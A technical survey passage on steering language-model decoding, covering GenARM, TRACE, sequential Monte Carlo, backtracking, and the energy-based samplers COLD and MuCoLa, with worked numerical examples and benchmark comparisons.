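An ordinary reward model is meant to score only finished texts. ARGS, an earlier method, applies one to unfinished texts anyway, so its scores reflect only the text so far and not how it might continue. Transfer-Q generates a continuation for each candidate token and scores the result, which is slow.

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, instead train a language model whose log-probabilities serve as rewards. The reward of a text is the sum of log p_r(token) over its tokens, where p_r is the reward model's probability. Training uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and minimises

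−log σ(β_r × (log p_r(preferred reply) − log p_r(rejected reply)))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β_r is a fixed scale. The loss falls as the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one. To generate text, the decoder samples from

p(token) ∝ p_base(token) × p_r(token)^(1/β)

One run of each model scores every token in the vocabulary. Xu and colleagues proved that this form does not limit which rewards can be assigned to whole texts, because any such reward can be written as a log-probability plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

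Despite the proof, the token-by-token rule isn't exact, as the example with A and B shows. Suppose each token has one good ending and one bad one, and the two good texts earn equally high rewards. An ideal p_r gives each good text a probability of one half and the bad texts almost none. A and B therefore get equal probabilities, and the decoder picks A half the time, just as it does with the method that ignores future text. The reward model would have to account for how rarely the base model reaches the good ending after A, but comparisons between finished texts don't contain that information. A real p_r starts as a copy of a language model and may keep some of its tendencies, so the error could be smaller in practice.

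GenARM still worked well in tests. GPT-4 judged 7B models' replies to 300 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. GenARM won 65% of comparisons with ARGS and lost 26%, with similar results against Transfer-Q. Against a model tuned with DPO, it won 48% and lost 45%. GenARM took 7.3 seconds to generate 128 tokens, while Transfer-Q took 130.5. Using a 7B reward model to steer the 70B version of Tulu 2, an open chat model, recovered over 70% of the improvement that DPO gave the 70B model.

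### Computing the average with a simpler model

TRACE, a method from Weng and colleagues, replaces the language model's continuations with those of a hidden Markov model, for which it can compute the average exactly. It therefore avoids both sampling continuations and training a predictor of the future.

A hidden Markov model is a much simpler model of text. At each position, it is in one of a fixed number of hidden states. The state alone determines the probabilities of the current token and the next state. Weng and colleagues fit one to texts sampled from the base model and reuse it for every attribute.

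The attribute classifier must be simple too. It gives every token in the vocabulary a weight between 0 and 1, and multiplies the weights of a text's tokens to get the chance that the text has the attribute. If the attribute is non-toxicity, a token that often appears in toxic text gets a low weight.

The calculation starts at the end of the text and works backwards. Suppose there are two hidden states, calm and hostile. Tokens have an average weight of 0.99 in the calm state and 0.90 in the hostile state. A calm state is followed by another calm state 90% of the time, and a hostile state by another hostile state 80% of the time. With one token left, the expected weight from a hostile state is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.918, and from a calm state it is 0.981. With two tokens left, the calculation multiplies each possible next state's average weight by the one-token expected weight from that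 state, then averages the products using the same transition probabilities. This gives 0.855 from a hostile state and 0.957 from a calm one.

These numbers don't depend on the prefix, so TRACE computes them once in advance. During generation, it estimates how likely each hidden state is after a candidate token, uses those probabilities to average the stored numbers, and multiplies the average by the weights of the tokens so far. The result replaces the predicted chance in the FUDGE rule.

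On the standard toxicity test with GPT-2 Large, TRACE had a toxicity probability of 0.026 and a perplexity of 27.5. The toxicity score isn't directly comparable with the 0.128 for DExperts, because unsteered GPT-2 scored only 0.254 in this test, about half its score in the DExperts test. Relative to unsteered GPT-2 in each test, TRACE cut toxicity probability by 90% and DExperts by 75%.

The comparison with DPO is fairer because Weng and colleagues ran DPO themselves. DPO matched TRACE's 0.026 but produced less varied text. On Gemma-2B, a newer Google model, TRACE lowered toxicity probability from 0.23 to 0.02, while DPO lowered it to 0.06. Generating text with TRACE took about 10% longer than without steering, and fitting the weights for a new attribute took about ten seconds.

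TRACE is fast because it makes two approximations. Its hidden Markov model only roughly matches how the base model continues a text, and its classifier gives a word the same weight in every context. The word "her" gets the same weight after "he grabbed" as in a harmless phrase, so TRACE can distinguish the two uses only through the words likely to follow. Weng and colleagues found that neural classifiers predicted toxicity scores clearly better. TRACE's results suggest that looking ahead can make up for much of a classifier's crudeness, at least for toxicity, where individual words are highly informative.

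### How small errors add up

The token-by-token rule is exact only because each step's numerator cancels the next step's denominator. With estimates, this cancellation can fail, because a prefix's estimate should equal the average of the estimates one token later, and a separately trained predictor is not guaranteed to satisfy this.

Rohatgi and colleagues show the consequences with a model that writes a, b or c with equal probability, and a rule that forbids c. Exact conditioning picks a and b equally often. If the predictor overestimates by 10% after every a, the decoder picks a 52.4% of the time. This hardly matters for one token, but the errors compound, and a text of 100 a's becomes about 105 times too likely. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the number of a's is typically too high by one and a half standard deviations. The error in the distribution grows with the square root of the length.

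A predictor's correct scores can also come too late to steer the text. In a second example, the score distinguishes a good token from a bad one only after the next token has been added. Every candidate therefore has the same score when the token is chosen, so the decoder samples from the unsteered base model.

Neither problem arises if the estimates are the exact values for some other reward. The decoder then samples correctly for that other reward, and the error doesn't grow with length. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this is why values taken from the log ratio of two models often steer better than separately trained values. TRACE doesn't fully meet this condition, because its estimates are consistent with the hidden Markov model's continuations, which differ from the base model's.

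### Keeping many drafts

One response to imperfect predictions is to write several drafts at once and move computation to the better ones. Sequential Monte Carlo does this in three steps, which *Sampling for Quality* (2026) sets out for language models:

1. Extend every draft by a token or a block, usually by sampling from the base model.
2. Weight each draft by its new estimated value divided by its old one.
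3. When the weights become too uneven, resample: draw a new set of drafts in proportion to their weights, so that good drafts are copied and poor ones disappear.

Suppose ten drafts start with five A's and five B's. If the predictor accurately estimates a 0.1 chance that an A draft will have the attribute and a 0.9 chance for a B draft, resampling leaves about one A and nine B's, as exact conditioning requires. If it gives both tokens 0.5, all ten drafts survive, and the decoder then checks the finished texts for the attribute. On average, 0.5 A drafts and 4.5 B drafts pass, so picking a survivor at random gives A about 10% of the time. The final check corrects the predictor's mistake if enough drafts remain.

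Better estimates waste fewer drafts. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the best intermediate score is the expected final score over the model's continuations. This is usually impractical to compute, so a designer can write a substitute by hand. For example, if the goal is a sentence with a particular grammatical construction, the substitute can give higher scores to drafts that already contain words typical of that construction.

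Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, proved how the error depends on the number of drafts N and the number of steps H:

error ≤ √(H² × C × (D + 1) / N)

The error is the largest difference between the probabilities that the sampler and the target distribution give to the same set of texts. C is the largest factor by which exact steering multiplies any token's probability, and D measures how far the estimates are from the true values. Doubling the number of steps quadruples the number of drafts needed for the same guarantee. The bound is very conservative. With perfect estimates, C = 2 and 100 steps, it guarantees an error below 0.1 only with two million drafts.

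Even with perfect estimates, however, sequential Monte Carlo needs a number of drafts that grows at least as fast as the square root of the text's length, whereas the token-by-token rule would need only one. Golowich and colleagues remove this weakness by accepting or rejecting each extension at random according to its estimated value. They also proved that, when the estimates are imperfect, no method of this kind can work with a fixed number of drafts for texts of every length unless it looks further ahead.

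In a controlled test where the base model and the target were the same language model with different prompts, both C and D predicted the sampling error well. Golowich and colleagues then compared sequential Monte Carlo with best-of-32 on the 500 problems of Math500, running each method 100 times per problem with 32 drafts. Sequential Monte Carlo was more accurate on most problems, but better estimates of the future often went with lower accuracy. Solving a problem requires one correct answer, not a faithful sample of all the ways to reach it, so a theory of sampling error may not be the right guide for mathematics.

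### Going back

A language model can backtrack by deleting its last few tokens and generating again. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) measured how much this helps a small model at prefixes where it tends to go wrong. Without backtracking, the model's completions were correct 33% of the time. Deleting one token first raised this to 37%, and deleting eight raised it to 79%, because the mistake often lay several tokens back.

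Rohatgi and colleagues turned backtracking into a sampling method called VGB. At each step, the decoder either adds a token or deletes the last one. The weight for adding a token is p_base(token) × the estimated value of the new prefix, as in the ordinary rule. The weight for deleting the last token is the estimated value of the current prefix.

If the current prefix's estimated value equals the average for its possible extensions, the decoder deletes the last token half the time. If the prefix has an estimated value of 0.8 but its extensions average only 0.2, the decoder deletes the last token with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. The decoder can therefore undo a bad token even when the estimates drop only one token later.

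If every estimate is within a constant factor of the true value and the decoder has access to the true reward of finished texts, the distribution of finished texts can come as close as desired to the target. In theory, the number of steps needed grows with the cube of the text's length, or with its square after a refinement. Sequential Monte Carlo can extend its drafts in parallel, so its running time grows only in proportion to length.

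The tests so far are small. Rohatgi and colleagues had Qwen2.5-0.5B write test cases for a Python function, and compared the distribution of the valid ones with the distribution that exact conditioning would give. Backtracking reduced the error in the length distribution from 92 to 70, but made no clear difference to the test cases' data types or variety.

They also asked the model for 32-token sentences without the letter "e". The only guidance was whether the text so far contained an "e", so ordinary decoding banned the letter at each step. GPT-4o-mini judged the sentences written with backtracking more coherent, and a larger Qwen model gave them higher probabilities. Backtracking can therefore recover some of the quality lost by checking only the text so far, without a trained predictor, if there is enough compute for the extra steps.

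## Scoring whole texts with an energy function and sampling by Langevin dynamics

Energy-based methods keep a rough version of the whole text and revise every position at once, so the last word can influence the first. A decoder that backtracks can undo a choice, but it still builds its text from left to right. The best-known energy-based method is COLD, which Qin, Welleck and others built around an unmodified GPT-2 XL in 2022.

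### Why a fixed ending is hard to reach from the left

Suppose a story begins "The cat was hungry" and has to end "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry". A model must supply the middle, for instance "She ate a mouse". Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, use this example and write the target as

p(middle given beginning and ending) ∝ p(beginning + middle + ending)

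A language model can score any complete proposal in one run. Writing the middle token by token is much harder, because for each candidate token the FUDGE rule requires the probability that this exact ending will follow. Estimating that probability by sampling continuations is impractical. If each of the ending's nine tokens had a probability of 0.1, only one continuation in a billion would contain the ending.

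The decoder can start from a fixed beginning with no extra computation, but a fixed ending requires a sum over every possible text between the two. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, proved that such sums are #P-hard in the worst case, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle. Their proof applies even when the only constraint is that the text stop after a set number of tokens.

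The difficulty comes from steering a fixed model, and a model trained for the task can avoid it. In one test in *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* (2022), short restaurant reviews had to come within two tokens of a target length. FUDGE managed this 47% of the time. A GPT-2 fine-tuned with the target length in its input did so at least 98% of the time, although it also wrote from left to right. COLD was meant for cases where people lack the data or computing power for such training.

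### Energy

Suppose we have several functions f₁, f₂ and so on, each of which scores a whole text and gives higher values to better texts. One might measure fluency and another the presence of certain keywords. The energy is minus their weighted sum:

E(text) = −(λ₁f₁(text) + λ₂f₂(text) + …)

The weights λ are zero or positive. The energy defines a probability for every text:

p(text) = exp(−E(text)) / Z

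A text with energy 3 is therefore e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as one with energy 5. Z is the sum of exp(−E) over all possible texts, and there are too many to compute it. As with tuned models, Z cancels when we compare two texts. It also drops out of the gradient of log p, because it is the same for every text.

The targets of the earlier methods can all be written this way. Using log p_base and r/β as the two scores, each with weight 1, gives the best distribution under a KL penalty. Replacing r/β with α(log p_expert − log p_anti-expert) gives a whole-text version of DExperts. COLD mainly changes how the text is sampled, and it also allows added scores that depend on the whole text.

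### Soft tokens

Langevin dynamics follows a gradient in small steps, but words are discrete, so there is no small step from "thanked" towards "insulted". *COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) solves this by giving each position in the text a vector of logits, one for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, so each position holds a blend of tokens, called a soft token. To run GPT-2 on a soft token, COLD feeds it the average of the tokens' embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside the model), weighted by those probabilities.

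With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a ten-token text becomes about 500,000 adjustable numbers. COLD works on them as follows:

1. GPT-2 XL continues the prompt by always taking its most likely token. The logits it computes along the way are the starting values.
2. COLD computes the energy of the soft text and its gradient with respect to every logit.
3. It updates all the logits at once: new logits = old logits − η × gradient + random noise.
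4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for 2,000 iterations, with a step size η of 0.1.
5. It converts the soft text into words from left to right. At each position, GPT-2 lists the k most likely tokens given the words already chosen, and COLD takes the one with the highest soft logit.

The last step is there because the soft text is a compromise between several scores, and taking the top token at each position can give clumsy sentences.

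### The constraints

The fluency constraint compares the soft token's probabilities q with the probabilities that GPT-2 predicts from the preceding soft tokens:

f_fluency = sum over positions and tokens of p_base(token) × log q(token)

At each position, this fluency term is highest when q equals p_base, so it pulls each soft token towards GPT-2's whole distribution rather than its single most likely word. Qin and colleagues add a second fluency term from a right-to-left model, which predicts each token from the ones after it.

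The future-token constraint is the log-probability that GPT-2 assigns to a fixed ending given the preceding soft text. Its gradient carries information from the ending back to every earlier position.

The n-gram constraint is a smooth approximation to BLEU. With single words, it rewards soft text that gives the required keywords a high probability, and with pairs and triples of words, it rewards similarity to a reference sentence.

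| | Story bridging | Story rewriting | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of fluency, left to right | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Weight of fluency, right to left | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Weight of future tokens | 0.48 | none | 0.45 |
| Weight of n-gram match | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Length in tokens | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| k | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Drafts per output | 16 | 32 | 16 |

The weights are a poor guide to each term's influence because the scores are on different scales. In story bridging, the n-gram term had a weight of only 0.02, yet removing it hurt coherence more than removing any other single term. Qin and colleagues leave out the minus sign when they write the energy for each task, but their definition requires it because the sampler moves towards lower energy.

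### One update at one position

Suppose the letter example has a fixed ending: "She read the letter and ___ him, and he never wrote again." Suppose also that this ending is four times as likely after "insulted", and eight times as likely after "ignored", as it is after "thanked". Fluency and the future-token constraint each have a weight of 0.5, close to the weights for story bridging. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the ending's probability after a soft token be the average of its probabilities after the three words, weighted by q.

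Differentiating the energy then gives, for each token,

change in logit = η × [0.5 × (p_base − q) + 0.5 × q × (c/c̄ − 1)] + noise

where c is the chance of the ending after that token and c̄ is the average of c. At the start q equals p_base, so the fluency part is zero. In relative units c̄ is 2.85. For "thanked", the bracket comes to 0.5 × 0.547 × (1/2.85 − 1) = −0.177, and the logit falls from 2.000 to 1.982 before noise.

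| Token | Base probability | Relative chance of the ending | Logit after one update | Probability after many updates without noise | Exact infilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| thanked | 0.547 | 1 | 1.982 | 0.306 | 0.192 |
| insulted | 0.331 | 4 | 1.507 | 0.288 | 0.466 |
| ignored | 0.122 | 8 | 0.511 | 0.406 | 0.343 |

As q moves away from p_base, the fluency part begins to pull it back, and without noise the probabilities settle at the values in the fifth column. These differ from the exact infilling probabilities because the lowest-energy blend of the three words need not weight each word by its correct probability.

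The conversion to words can also undo the result. With k = 2, GPT-2's only candidates are "thanked" and "insulted", and COLD picks "thanked", which fits the ending worst. With k = 3, it picks "ignored". Qin and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in story bridging. When they raised k from 2 to 10, human ratings for fit with the ending rose from 2.88 to 3.09 out of 5, while grammar fell from 4.38 to 4.09. Coherence with the story as a whole hardly changed.

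A small k, the number of candidates at each position, keeps the output very close to the text GPT-2 rates as most probable. With k = 2, for example, ten positions allow at most 1,024 sentences. In the bridging and keyword tests, COLD also added the constraint words to the candidate list.

### Noise and effective temperature

Without noise, the Langevin update is ordinary gradient descent and stops at the nearest local minimum of the energy, even a shallow one. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that noise allows it to escape such minima, although in high dimensions the result depends heavily on the step size, the amount of noise and the number of iterations.

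The amount of noise also decides which distribution the procedure samples. For small steps, an update with step size η and noise of variance 2η samples from exp(−E). Now let the variance be some other number, s. A step of η on the energy E is the same as a step of ηT on the energy E/T, for any T, and the matching noise for that step has variance 2ηT. Setting 2ηT equal to s gives

T = s / (2η)

So the procedure samples from a distribution proportional to exp(−E/T), where T is the effective temperature. *Learning Energy-Based Models in High-Dimensional Spaces with Multi-scale Denoising Score Matching* (Li, Sommer and Chen, 2019) uses an equivalent update for images, with the temperature written explicitly as a factor in the noise.

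A one-dimensional example shows how accurate the formula is. If E = x²/2, the target distribution at T = 1 is a bell curve with variance 1. With η = 0.1 and s = 0.2, each update multiplies x by 0.9 and adds noise with variance 0.2, so the variance of x settles at 0.2 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 1.05. The extra 5% comes from the finite step size.

COLD keeps η at 0.1 and lowers the noise in stages, so the temperature falls. Qin and colleagues write the noise as N(0, σ) and don't say whether σ is a variance or a standard deviation.

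| From iteration | σ | T if σ is the variance | T if σ is the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 500 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.0125 |
| 1,500 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |

Either way, the temperature is above 1 for the first 500 iterations and below 1 for the remaining 1,500. At T = 5, a text whose energy is lower by 1 is favoured by a factor of only 1.2. At T = 0.05, the factor is about 485 million. By then the procedure is in effect minimising the energy, and its drafts differ because the early noise led them to different local minima.

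Qin and colleagues do this deliberately and describe it as a move from exploration to optimisation. Li, Sommer and Chen cool their image sampler for the same reason. But the convergence theorem that Qin and colleagues cite covers a different schedule, in which the step size shrinks along with the noise and T stays at 1. COLD uses a fixed step size and vanishing noise, so it doesn't end up sampling from exp(−E). Whether a sampler built on soft tokens could do so at T = 1 is a separate question.

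A mismatch between step size and noise can also be accidental. *Conditional Energy-Based Models for Implicit Policies* (2022) attributes one to an apparent transcription error in an earlier method's Langevin step, and suggests that the mismatch made the method behave more like gradient descent.

### Bridging two sentences

In their first test, Qin and colleagues gave COLD the first and last sentences of a short story and asked for a sentence to connect them. One story begins "Arnold was scared of cats" and ends "Arnold dumped his girlfriend". COLD generated "He had girlfriend who was a cat lover", which is missing an article but explains the break-up. GPT-2, given only the first sentence, generated a continuation in which Arnold was afraid of the dark.

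The main competing method was DELOREAN, introduced in *Back to the Future* (2020). It also revises a vector of logits at every position, alternating between two passes. A backward pass moves the logits along the gradient that makes the ending more likely, and a forward pass recomputes them with GPT-2 from left to right. DELOREAN mixes the two sets of logits, draws a candidate sentence after each round, and finally uses another model to select the most coherent candidate.

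Crowd workers rated 200 examples on a five-point scale. COLD scored 2.96 for coherence with both sentences, slightly higher than DELOREAN's 2.87. Qin and colleagues gave no error bars, and what appears to be the same COLD configuration scored 2.92 and 2.83 when rated again for two other comparisons. COLD had a clearer advantage in grammar. It also fitted the ending better, while DELOREAN fitted the beginning better.

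It is also unclear how much of COLD's score comes from the energy. COLD generates 16 drafts for each story, ranks them by the perplexity of the complete three-sentence story, and keeps the best five. From those, it takes the draft whose text together with the ending has the lowest perplexity. This kind of selection can improve results substantially by itself. In the DELOREAN experiments, a plain GPT-2 that saw both sentences scored 0.108 for overall coherence on a scale from 0 to 1. Generating 20 candidates and keeping the most coherent raised this to 0.236. DELOREAN scored 0.297 and human writers 0.783, so selection alone accounted for about two thirds of the improvement from the plain model to DELOREAN. Qin and colleagues didn't run the corresponding baseline for COLD, which would use the same ranking to select one of 16 ordinary GPT-2 continuations.

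Models trained for the task did much better than COLD on automatic measures. *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* compares COLD with two such models, both trained from scratch on 98,000 five-sentence stories. The first is a diffusion model with 80 million parameters, which starts from random noise and refines the whole text over many steps. The second is an ordinary left-to-right model trained on stories rearranged to put the final sentence before the middle one, so that a fixed ending became part of the prefix.

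| Method | BLEU |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, beginning only | 0.9 |
| DELOREAN | 1.6 |
| COLD | 1.8 |
| Diffusion model trained on stories | 7.1 |
| Left-to-right model trained to fill gaps | 6.7 |

BLEU scores are low for all methods on this task because many different sentences can connect the same two sentences. Even human-written connecting sentences scored 8.25 in the DELOREAN tests. The trained models also had an advantage because they learned the style of the reference sentences. Still, where suitable data exist, rearranging the training data looks much simpler than running 2,000 rounds of gradient steps.

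### Rewriting an ending

The second test used TIMETRAVEL, a dataset from *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation* (2019) with nearly 30,000 revised stories. Each example gives a story, a change to one of its early events, and an ending to adapt to that change with as few edits as possible. Qin and colleagues used only the first sentence of each ending to limit the amount of computation.

COLD's energy function favors endings that read fluently after the changed event and share word pairs and triples with the old ending. These two aims conflict, and a method can do well on one by ignoring the other. Crowd workers rated 200 examples on a scale from 1 to 3.

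| Method | Overlap with the correct edits | Keeps the old ending's details (human) | Fits the new event (human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, old ending ignored | 50.56 | 1.21 | 2.30 |
| DELOREAN | 52.90 | 1.81 | 1.92 |
| COLD | 56.84 | 1.82 | 2.12 |
| Mix-and-Match (BERT-large) | 84.79 | not rated | not rated |

COLD's endings kept as much of the old ending as DELOREAN's and fit the new event better. This result is stronger evidence for COLD than the bridging test. In one story, a man at a pawn store finds a crystal and buys it for three thousand dollars, but in the revision he sells some antiques instead. DELOREAN repeated the old sentence about buying "it", although there was no longer anything to buy. In COLD's ending, he buys a thousand dollars' worth of gold.

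Mix-and-Match also samples from an energy function, but it works directly on words and doesn't use gradients. It had by far the highest overlap score but the lowest automatic coherence score, 66 against 73 for COLD. Qin and colleagues think it got stuck near the original ending, which gradients and early noise are supposed to help COLD escape.

Researchers still use TIMETRAVEL. Girard and Piccardi (2026), in *DTO*, report that large language models have made much progress on the task but that it is still hard for them, because it requires small edits to only a few words. Their method trains a model through soft tokens, much like COLD's, so that the gradient of an evaluation score can reach the model's weights.

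### Including keywords

For the third test, Qin and colleagues asked for a sentence containing every word, exactly as given, in a set from CommonGen, a collection of everyday concepts. The energy combined the n-gram constraint with the future-token constraint, applied here as if the list of keywords were the text that came next. Coverage is the average percentage of keywords that appear, and people rated fluency from 1 to 3.

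| Method | Coverage | Perplexity | Fluency (human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMH | 71.3% | 1,545 | 1.72 |
| NeuroLogic | 91.0% | 29 | 2.53 |
| COLD | 94.5% | 55 | 2.07 |

NeuroLogic is a form of beam search designed to include given keywords in the text. COLD included slightly more of the keywords, but its text had almost twice the perplexity and received clearly lower human ratings. Given "hand", "sink", "soap" and "wash", NeuroLogic wrote about washing clothes in the sink. COLD wrote "The sink soap is a hand wash soap made from natural ingredients", which contains all four words but seems to string nouns together just to fit them in.

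COLD's small lead in coverage is uncertain for two reasons. In its original tests, *NeuroLogic Decoding* (2020) accepted inflected forms such as "wrote" for "write", and one fine-tuned GPT-2 reached 97.7% coverage under that rule. Requiring exact forms may therefore have put NeuroLogic at a disadvantage. Qin and colleagues also report that COLD included 4.24 keywords on average and NeuroLogic 3.30. Dividing these averages by the coverage percentages implies about 4.5 keywords per set for COLD and 3.6 for NeuroLogic, although both should have had the same sets.

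Better methods for including required keywords soon appeared. *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) used a hidden Markov model to guide GPT-2, as TRACE later did for toxicity, and got every keyword into every sentence. Prompting has also improved. In *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer* (2024), GPT-4 was given the keywords in a prompt and used all of them in 95% of its sentences, while Llama 2 13B did so in only 55%. This is a stricter measure than COLD's average coverage.

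### Choosing the length in advance

COLD has to fix the number of positions before it starts, because its gradient steps adjust a fixed set of numbers. If the ten or twenty tokens don't complete a sentence, GPT-2 finishes it by adding its most likely tokens, which the energy function doesn't score. This is awkward in story bridging, because the future-token constraint shapes the text so that the ending can follow the tenth token, but GPT-2 may then add several words between them.

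Later generators that work on whole texts had the same problem. *DreamOn* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter diffusion model to fill gaps in short stories. The model's output was considerably worse when the gap was preset to 4 or 32 tokens and didn't match the length of the missing sentence. Training the model to adjust the length as it writes largely solved this.

People can now fill gaps in stories by asking a chat model. Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026), in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, prompted 20 open models to restore one to three missing sentences in stories, news and encyclopedia articles. When the models were given moderately detailed instructions, GPT-4.1-mini rated their results 3.80 out of 5 on average. Gemma 2 2B, which is only slightly larger than the GPT-2 XL model that COLD steered, scored highest at 4.02. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model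 scored lower. The test didn't include the strongest commercial models.

The recent approaches listed in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) use energy functions in training rather than applying them to a finished model. They train a diffusion model, a reward model or an entire transformer around an energy function. Kathuria and Kumar (2026), in *Leveraging Pretrained Language Models as Energy Functions for Glauber Dynamics Text Diffusion*, come closer to COLD's original idea by using an existing language model as the energy function inside a diffusion model. This diffusion model works on actual tokens, so it needs no soft text, and its output is competitive with that of left-to-right models of similar size.

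## Whether gradient-based samplers reach the distribution they aim at

COLD's soft tokens take up a lot of memory, and a low-energy blend of tokens may not correspond to any good sentence. *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022) introduced MuCoLa, which also uses Langevin dynamics but works on token embeddings and returns to real tokens after every step. Both methods are meant to draw texts from the distribution that their energy function defines, but later work showed that neither does.

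### MuCoLa's steps and thresholds

An embedding in GPT-2 XL is a vector of 1,600 numbers, so for a ten-token text MuCoLa adjusts 16,000 numbers, while COLD adjusts about 500,000. With GPT-2 Large, Kumar and colleagues could generate texts of up to 500 tokens, even with constraints. When they used logits instead, they ran out of memory beyond 20 tokens on the largest GPU they tried.

MuCoLa works as follows:

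1. It starts with the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens.
2. It computes the energy of the text and the gradient with respect to every embedding.
3. It moves each embedding a step down the gradient and adds random noise.
4. It replaces each resulting vector with the nearest embedding of a real token.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 up to 250 times.

In early experiments without the projection in step 4, most low-energy results were garbled text. The projection also cancels small steps, because a vector that is still closest to its old token after step 3 goes back to where it started.

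COLD gives each constraint a fixed weight, which is hard to choose when the scores are on different scales. In MuCoLa, the user instead sets a limit ε for each constraint score f, such as a toxicity probability below 0.01. With one constraint, the energy is

E(text) = −log p_base(text) + λ × (f(text) − ε)

and after each step the multiplier λ changes to

new λ = max(0, λ + a × (f(text) − ε))

where a is a step size. Suppose a is 1 and ε is 0.01. While the toxicity probability is 0.30, λ grows by 0.29 at each step, so the constraint pulls harder and harder. Once the probability falls to 0.005, λ shrinks by 0.005 at each step until it reaches zero. Kumar and colleagues use a damped version of this rule for stability.

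When λ is zero, MuCoLa's energy contains only the base model's log-probability. Its target is therefore the base model's distribution restricted to texts that satisfy the constraints, which is the same as exact conditioning. In COLD, by contrast, a constraint keeps influencing the text even after the text satisfies it.

MuCoLa's noise schedule works against this goal. The noise has variance 2ηβ, where η is the step size, so by the formula derived for COLD the effective temperature is β. Kumar and colleagues lower β towards zero during the run, so MuCoLa, like COLD, ends by minimising the energy rather than sampling from the distribution it defines. This is consistent with the fact that many of MuCoLa's 50-token continuations ended in repeated phrases, to which language models often give very high probabilities.

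To make MuCoLa include required keywords, Kumar and colleagues defined a distance between each keyword's embedding and the text, with a limit low enough to ensure that the word appears. On CommonGen, MuCoLa reached 99.7% coverage with a perplexity of 23.5, compared with 94.5% and 55 for COLD. Human raters scored its fluency at 2.29 out of 3, between the scores for COLD and NeuroLogic. The coverage figures may not be strictly comparable, because Kumar and colleagues define coverage as the share of sentences that contain every keyword, while COLD's figure is the average share of keywords included.

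MuCoLa takes 15 to 20 times as long as ordinary left-to-right generation, and the user still has to fix the length in advance.

### Why both samplers have the wrong limit

If we run a correct sampler for long enough, it produces each text with the probability that the target distribution assigns it. Du, Amini and colleagues (2024) showed in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* that COLD and MuCoLa do not do this, however long they run.

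They used a toy language model with a vocabulary of two words, −1 and +1, whose embeddings are those numbers. The positions in a text form a ring, and the energy is lower when neighbouring words match. The model is small enough that they could calculate the exact probability of every text.

A version with two positions shows the problem. Let the energy be −x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the words at the two positions, each coded as 1 or −1. The energy is −1 when the words match and 1 when they differ, so each matching text is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as each non-matching one. The words should therefore match with probability 0.881.

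COLD lets x₁ and x₂ be any numbers. But the energy −x₁x₂ then falls without limit as both numbers grow, and the sampler drifts to infinity. We can prevent this by adding (c/2)(x₁² + x₂²) to the energy, with c greater than 1. This doesn't change the distribution over real texts, because both squares equal 1 and every text's energy rises by c. But the choice of c strongly affects the continuous distribution. If we read positive numbers as +1 and negative numbers as −1, the two words match with probability 0.667 when c is 2 and 0.532 when c is 10.

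The continuous distribution also depends on energies at points that correspond to no text, so the energies of real texts don't determine it. Du and colleagues explain that this problem remains even with COLD's softmax, which places every blend between real embeddings.

MuCoLa visits only real texts, but it uses only the slope of the energy at each one. Two energy functions can have the same slopes at every real text and still give those texts different energies, and MuCoLa behaves the same with either one. In the two-position example, its words match with probability 0.748 at a step size of 0.1 and 0.775 at a step size of 2, and no step size gives a higher probability.

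For the ring, Du and colleagues plotted the total variation distance between each method's long-run distribution and the target. The bound for sequential Monte Carlo uses the same measure of error. COLD's distribution was far from the target. MuCoLa's never matched the target but came close at some step sizes, which may be why MuCoLa does better than COLD on real tasks.

### Accepting and rejecting proposals

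The standard repair is the Metropolis–Hastings rule. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) uses it as a correction that gives an easily sampled process the right long-run distribution. The sampler proposes a new text and accepts it with probability

min(1, [p(new) × q(old given new)] / [p(old) × q(new given old)])

where p is the target distribution and q is the probability of making that proposal. If the sampler rejects the new text, it keeps the old one and counts it again. The constant Z cancels out of the ratio.

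MuCoLa can't use this rule because q is too hard to compute. q is the probability that a noisy step lands closer to one embedding than to any other, so computing it requires integrating over an irregular region in about a thousand dimensions. Du and colleagues tried approximate integration methods, but these barely worked beyond 100 dimensions.

Their solution is to propose real tokens directly. At each position, every token in the vocabulary gets the weight

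exp(−½ × gradient × (new − old) − (distance between new and old)² / (2α))

where new and old are embeddings and α is the step size. The first term favours tokens that the gradient predicts will lower the energy. The second penalises distant tokens, for which the gradient is a poor guide. Dividing each weight by their sum gives q exactly.

In the two-position example, suppose the current text is (+1, +1) and α is 2. Each word then changes with probability 0.119, so the sampler proposes (−1, +1) with probability 0.119 × 0.881 = 0.105. From (−1, +1), each word changes with probability 0.5, so the sampler proposes the return with probability 0.25. The new text is only 0.135 times as likely as the old one under the target. The acceptance probability is therefore

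0.135 × 0.25 / 0.105 = 0.32

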